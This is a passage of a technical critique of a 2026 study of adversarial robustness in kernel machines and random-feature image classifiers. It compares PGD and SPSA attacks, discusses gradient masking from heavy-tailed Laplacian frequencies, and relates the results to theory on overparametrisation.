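Smooth loss surfaces are the paper's main defence of its attacks, but the two-centre example showed why they are not enough. A better defence is that SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did no better than PGD on any model except the Laplacian random-feature classifiers. However, SPSA used the same softmax loss, and the paper's table of SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression omits KMNIST.

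Yadav and colleagues respond to the objection that the datasets are simple by arguing that a lightweight kernel machine is a reasonable alternative for simple tasks. Ridge regression trains on ten classes in about 30 seconds, compared with 240 for LeNet. If the result holds, it would be useful for tasks like these even if it does not extend to large photographs.

The 2026 comparison offers no theory for why kernel machines should be more robust, and names a proof of a gap in distance to the decision boundary as a goal for future work. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* proves that kernel classifiers approach the best possible combination of accuracy and robustness as the training set grows, if the classes are well separated. The proof requires similarity to decay faster than any inverse polynomial of distance, which holds for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. It doesn't show how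 close kernel classifiers get to that optimum with 60,000 training images. Wang's thesis, which the comparison describes as the closest earlier study, reached a less favourable conclusion about kernel classifiers.

### Attacks that would test the logistic model

The 73.4% on KMNIST would be weak evidence of robustness if PGD had moved the images that stayed correctly classified far from all the training images. With a length scale of 2, the value chosen for MARK, a training image at distance 6 from a test image has a similarity of 0.011. Changing every pixel by 40/255 moves the test image an L2 distance of 4.4, and if that movement is directly away from the training image, the similarity falls to about 0.0000014. If the similarities for every class fall this way, the probabilities all approach 10% and the softmax loss levels off near 2.30. The predicted label stays correct as long as the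 image's own class remains slightly ahead.

This is easy to check by looking at the predicted probabilities for the images that survived the attack. If most of these images have probabilities close to 10% for every class, the attack probably failed to find a useful search direction. If the classifier is still confident in the right class, either the decision boundary is far away or the attack got stuck near its starting point.

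The next test is to attack the difference f_y − fⱼ for each of the nine wrong classes and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. The attacker should use the logarithmic form of each difference, log P − log N, so that the gradient doesn't shrink with distance, and start from several points.

Some of PGD's starting points should come from the other classes. For each wrong class, the attacker can take the nearest training image and clip each of its pixels to within 40/255 of the original image's, which gives the permitted image closest to that training image. The classifier may already mislabel this image. If not, PGD can continue from there rather than from a point where the gradient leads away from all the training images.

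Transfer attacks would take even less computation, because Yadav and colleagues could test the logistic model on the adversarial examples they made for the Gaussian SVM, ridge regression and LeNet without computing new gradients. The Gaussian SVM uses the same kind of kernel as the logistic model, and PGD at 40/255 reduced its accuracy to 3.9%. If the logistic model misclassified more than 26.6% of the examples in any one of the three sets, its robust accuracy would have to be below 73.4%.

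## Random-feature classifiers whose robustness vanishes under a gradient-free attack

Yadav and colleagues found clear gradient masking in one kind of model, the random-feature classifier, which approximates a kernel machine with much less computation. With a Laplacian kernel, the classifier still labeled most images correctly under PGD at attack budgets where it labeled fewer than one in ten correctly under SPSA, which only compares the model's outputs.

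### A kernel as an average of waves

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels depend only on the difference between two inputs, and any such kernel is an average over random waves:

K(x, z) = E[2 cos(w·x + b) · cos(w·z + b)].

The vector w is the wave's frequency, which sets its direction and how fast it oscillates, and b is a random shift between 0 and 2π. Two nearby inputs sit at almost the same point on most waves, so the products average close to 1. Distant inputs sit at unrelated points, so the products cancel and average close to 0.

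Rahimi and Recht proposed in 2007 to draw m frequencies once and use only those. The classifier's score is then a weighted sum of m waves,

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ · √(2/m) · cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and training only has to find the weights θⱼ. The classifier doesn't store the training images, so the time it takes to label an input doesn't grow with the training set. In the 2026 experiments, training on ten classes took about one second, compared with 30 for kernel ridge regression. SNGP uses the same kind of features in its last layer.

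The choice of kernel determines how to draw the frequencies. For the Gaussian kernel, every entry of w is an independent normal number with standard deviation 1/σ. For the Laplacian kernel, w follows a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. *A spectral mixture representation of isotropic kernels* (2024) explains that one can get such frequencies by multiplying a Gaussian vector by a random scale. In the Laplacian case,

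w = g / (σ|u|),

where g is a vector of standard normal numbers and u is one more standard normal number. When u happens to be close to zero, every entry of w becomes large at once. Ahir and Pandit (2025), in *Feature maps for the Laplacian kernel and its generalizations*, describe these weights as heavy-tailed and weakly coupled. Both also worked on the 2026 comparison.

For images of 784 pixels, nearly all of 50,000 Gaussian frequencies have lengths within about 12% of the average. Among 50,000 Laplacian frequencies, about 5% are more than ten times the median length, about 27 are more than a thousand times the median, and the longest is typically tens of thousands of times the median. *Spatial Analysis Made Easy with Linear Regression and Kernels* (2019) shows that functions built from such waves are smooth with Gaussian frequencies and very rough with Cauchy ones.

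### PGD against SPSA

The table gives the percentage of images that two random-feature classifiers still labelled correctly under L∞ attacks. Both used 50,000 features and the softmax (cross-entropy) loss.

| ε | Laplacian, KMNIST, PGD | Laplacian, KMNIST, SPSA | Gaussian, Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Gaussian, Fashion-MNIST, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43 | 89.43 | 89.66 | 89.66 |
| 1/255 | 87.22 | 77.11 | 84.63 | 85.69 |
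| 4/255 | 85.84 | 56.25 | 63.72 | 69.58 |
| 8/255 | 84.62 | 30.12 | 42.91 | 49.19 |
| 12/255 | 83.59 | 15.28 | 28.26 | 37.12 |
| 20/255 | 81.08 | 8.55 | 6.85 | 15.96 |
| 40/255 | 71.15 | 8.07 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

For the Laplacian classifier, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 54 percentage points at 8/255 and at least 72 at 20/255. Uesato and colleagues call this overestimate obscurity, and its true values are probably higher. Accuracy under SPSA stays at about 8% from 32/255 to 55/255, which suggests that SPSA also got stuck on some images.

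PGD was the stronger attack on the Gaussian classifier at every budget above zero. The two halves of the table use different datasets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel. But Yadav and colleagues also attacked both kinds of classifier on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, with different numbers of features and several random draws. They report masking for the Laplacian features under both the square and the cross-entropy loss, and none for the Gaussian features.

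Even without SPSA, the PGD results for the Laplacian classifier look suspicious. At 40/255, it kept 71.15% accuracy on KMNIST, almost 59 points more than the exact Laplacian logistic regression it approximates, which kept 12.49%. An approximation could be more robust than the original, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

SPSA reverses the ranking found with PGD. At 8/255, it left the exact machine with 88.00% accuracy and the random-feature version with 30.12%, although their clean accuracies differ by less than three points. The approximation therefore seems to be both much easier to fool and harder for PGD to attack.

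### Why the exact gradient misleads the attack

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the heavy-tailed frequencies. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so a very high-frequency wave can dominate the gradient even if it hardly affects the score. They argue that PGD can recover from some uninformative gradients over many steps, but much less well with Laplacian features. SPSA avoids the problem because it compares the loss at two points.

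In the earlier example of a rippled score, 2 − x + 0.1 · cos(100x), measuring 0.001 to either side was too short a distance to smooth out the ripple. It is long enough for a much faster and smaller ripple, such as

f(x) = 2 − x + 0.0005 · sin(100,000x).

The ripple's slope reaches 50, so the exact gradient has the wrong sign at about 49% of inputs. But the ripple is only 0.0005 high, so it changes a slope estimated from points 0.001 on either side of the input by at most 0.5, and that estimate always has the right sign.

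In the 2026 experiments, SPSA used this same distance of 0.001 at all budgets from 1/255 upwards. If the length scale is 1, the median Laplacian frequency is about 41, and SPSA measures the slope of a wave of that frequency almost exactly. The fastest of 50,000 waves has a frequency of more than a million. It can outweigh thousands of ordinary waves in the exact gradient, but SPSA cuts its influence on the estimate by a factor of over a thousand.

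Adding more features reduces the error in an estimated similarity but doesn't necessarily reduce the error in its slope, because an average of many Cauchy numbers is spread as widely as a single one. *LAPLEX* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the one-dimensional Laplacian kernel, where errors in the kernel's value shrink slowly with more features while errors in its gradient remain heavy-tailed. Rahimi and Recht's proof that the approximation converges uniformly doesn't cover this kernel, as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) points out.

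This may also explain why PGD works on the exact Laplacian machine. The exact kernel averages over infinitely many waves, and the fast ones cancel everywhere except at the training images, where they form the kernel's kink. A finite sample contains too few of the fastest waves for them to cancel.

### What the frequencies leave unexplained

Yadav and colleagues say that they have not fully characterised the masking. With the cross-entropy loss, the Laplacian classifier's robust accuracy rose with the number of features under both attacks. With the square loss, it varied erratically, although clean accuracy kept improving. The classifiers use the same kind of waves with either loss, so the frequencies alone can't explain the difference. One loss may give the fast waves more weight than the other, but Yadav and colleagues don't report the weights.

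The approximation is much easier to fool than the exact machine, and the heavy tails also don't fully explain why. Error in the approximate similarities may be part of the reason. With 50,000 features, a typical error is about 0.0045. The exact Laplacian similarity at distance 6 is 0.05 if the length scale is 2, but only 0.0025 if it is 1, which is smaller than the typical error. The error changes as the image changes, so an attacker can exploit it.

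The paper doesn't report a simple control that changes every pixel by ε in a random direction. If random changes alone lowered accuracy to 30% at 8/255, SPSA's success would be weak evidence that it can find the underlying slope.

A white-box attacker could test the explanation more directly by leaving the fastest waves out of the gradient but keeping them in the classifier. If PGD then did at least as well as SPSA, the fast waves would be the cause. The attacker could also make adversarial examples for the exact Laplacian machine, whose gradient is usable, and test them on the random-feature version.

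### The same check on exact kernel machines

SPSA was weaker than PGD on every exact kernel machine that Yadav and colleagues tested. These are the accuracies on KMNIST, in per cent, with the Laplacian random-feature classifier for comparison:

| Classifier | PGD, 20/255 | SPSA, 20/255 | PGD, 40/255 | SPSA, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 69.53 | 83.35 | 13.52 | 61.42 |
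| Laplacian logistic regression | 62.61 | 76.55 | 12.49 | 42.70 |
| Laplacian SVM | 60.43 | 83.66 | 11.37 | 69.24 |
| Gaussian SVM | 49.51 | 83.44 | 3.89 | 58.86 |
| Laplacian random features | 81.08 | 8.55 | 71.15 | 8.07 |

The pattern is the same on the other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST at 20/255, the Gaussian SVM had 8.29% accuracy under PGD and 50.23% under SPSA. On QMNIST at 40/255, Laplacian ridge regression had 30.93% under PGD and 79.32% under SPSA. The gaps were smaller for Gaussian logistic regression, which had 72.30% under PGD and 78.51% under SPSA on Fashion-MNIST at 8/255. They were also smaller for MARK, its adversarially trained version, which had 82.40% and 85.24% on KMNIST at 20/255.

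Yadav and colleagues conclude that this confirms the absence of gradient masking, but it shows only that the check found no sign of it. The check becomes less sensitive as PGD's advantage over SPSA grows. At 40/255, SPSA left the Laplacian SVM with 69.24% accuracy, although PGD had shown that the true figure was at most 11.37%, so SPSA missed adversarial examples for at least 57% of the images. If masking had weakened PGD so that it left 60% accuracy, SPSA would still have looked like the weaker attack, and the check would have missed the masking.

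SPSA missed most of the adversarial examples on an SVM but still reduced the Laplacian random-feature classifier to less than 10% accuracy. Its weakness on the SVM makes this result stronger evidence that the random-feature classifier is not robust.

Much of the attack's weakness probably comes from using only 16 or 32 random vectors for each gradient estimate. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran a much stronger check on an adversarially trained network, using 8,192 vectors per estimate and 40 iterations. The network's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and SPSA rarely did better than PGD on individual images. For a colour image of 3,072 values with derivatives of equal size, SPSA would get about 95% of the gradient signs right with 8,192 vectors, compared with about 56% with the 16 used in the 2026 check. An attack's failure to beat PGD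 is much better evidence against gradient masking when the attack comes this close to PGD.

The SPSA tables leave out Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, but testing it with even the weaker version of the attack might be informative. At 40/255, that version reduced the Gaussian SVM's accuracy to 58.86%, well below logistic regression's 73.4% under PGD.

### Do more features help or hurt?

For Gaussian random features, Yadav and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features, under both attacks and both losses. This appears to contradict Hassani and Javanmard's conclusion in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) that too many features can make a model less robust.

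Hassani and Javanmard studied regression, in which the model predicts a number. Their inputs are Gaussian vectors, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The model is a weighted sum of N random ReLU features, adversarially trained on n examples in d dimensions. They derived an exact formula for its worst-case squared error under L2 changes of size ε to the input, in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion.

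Without an attack, the error peaks when the number of features N equals the number of training examples n, and is lowest with infinitely many features. Under attack, the best N is often finite. With three examples per dimension and no label noise, the worst-case error at attack budgets up to 0.5 was lowest at some N larger than n and rose beyond it. At a budget of 0.1, with many more examples per dimension, the best N was sometimes smaller than n. In one case, with at least 100 examples per dimension, the error rose over the whole range of N.

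At budgets of 1 and above, the trained model did worse than one that always answers zero, however many features it had. At a budget of 1, even the rule that generated the data does no better than always answering zero, because a change of length 1 can shift the true linear function by as much as its standard deviation.

Yadav and colleagues say their findings "call into question the practical validity" of this theory, and suggest that it is too pessimistic because it assumes isotropic features, which vary equally in all directions. But the two studies differ in much more than this assumption. The 2026 random-feature classifiers used cosine features, were trained in the ordinary way, and classified real images. Hassani and Javanmard analysed adversarially trained models, so their result doesn't predict what ordinary training does.

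The ten-class experiments also barely reached overparametrisation, where features outnumber training examples. They used 10,000 to 60,000 features for about 60,000 training images, so the ratio of features to images, N/n, ran from about one-sixth to one. The two-class experiments did reach it, with up to 20,000 features for about 12,000 images, but they compared only two model sizes.

Approximation error is also a simpler explanation for the observed improvement. With few features, the classifier approximates its kernel machine poorly, and Yadav and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy were lower. Adding features reduces this error, so robust accuracy can rise towards that of the exact machine. A linear target like the one in the theory needs far fewer features, so adding more helps less.

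Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, analysed ordinary training, which is closer to the 2026 experiments. They measured sensitivity by

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖,

which is roughly the change in the score when an attacker may alter the input by a fixed fraction of its length, divided by that fraction. For random features that fit the training data exactly, they proved that S grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, no matter how many features the model has. Their proof requires far more features than examples, and an activation function whose average slope is not zero.

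This result is compatible with the trend for Gaussian features, because it sets a minimum sensitivity but doesn't imply that more features increase it. The minimum grows slowly, doubling only when the training set becomes 64 times larger. The theorem applies only when there are far fewer training examples than d³ᐟ², which is about 22,000 for 784 pixels, so it doesn't cover the full 60,000-image datasets. Testing either theory on such images would require ordinary and adversarial training with several times more features than examples, and attacks strong enough to rule out masking at each size.
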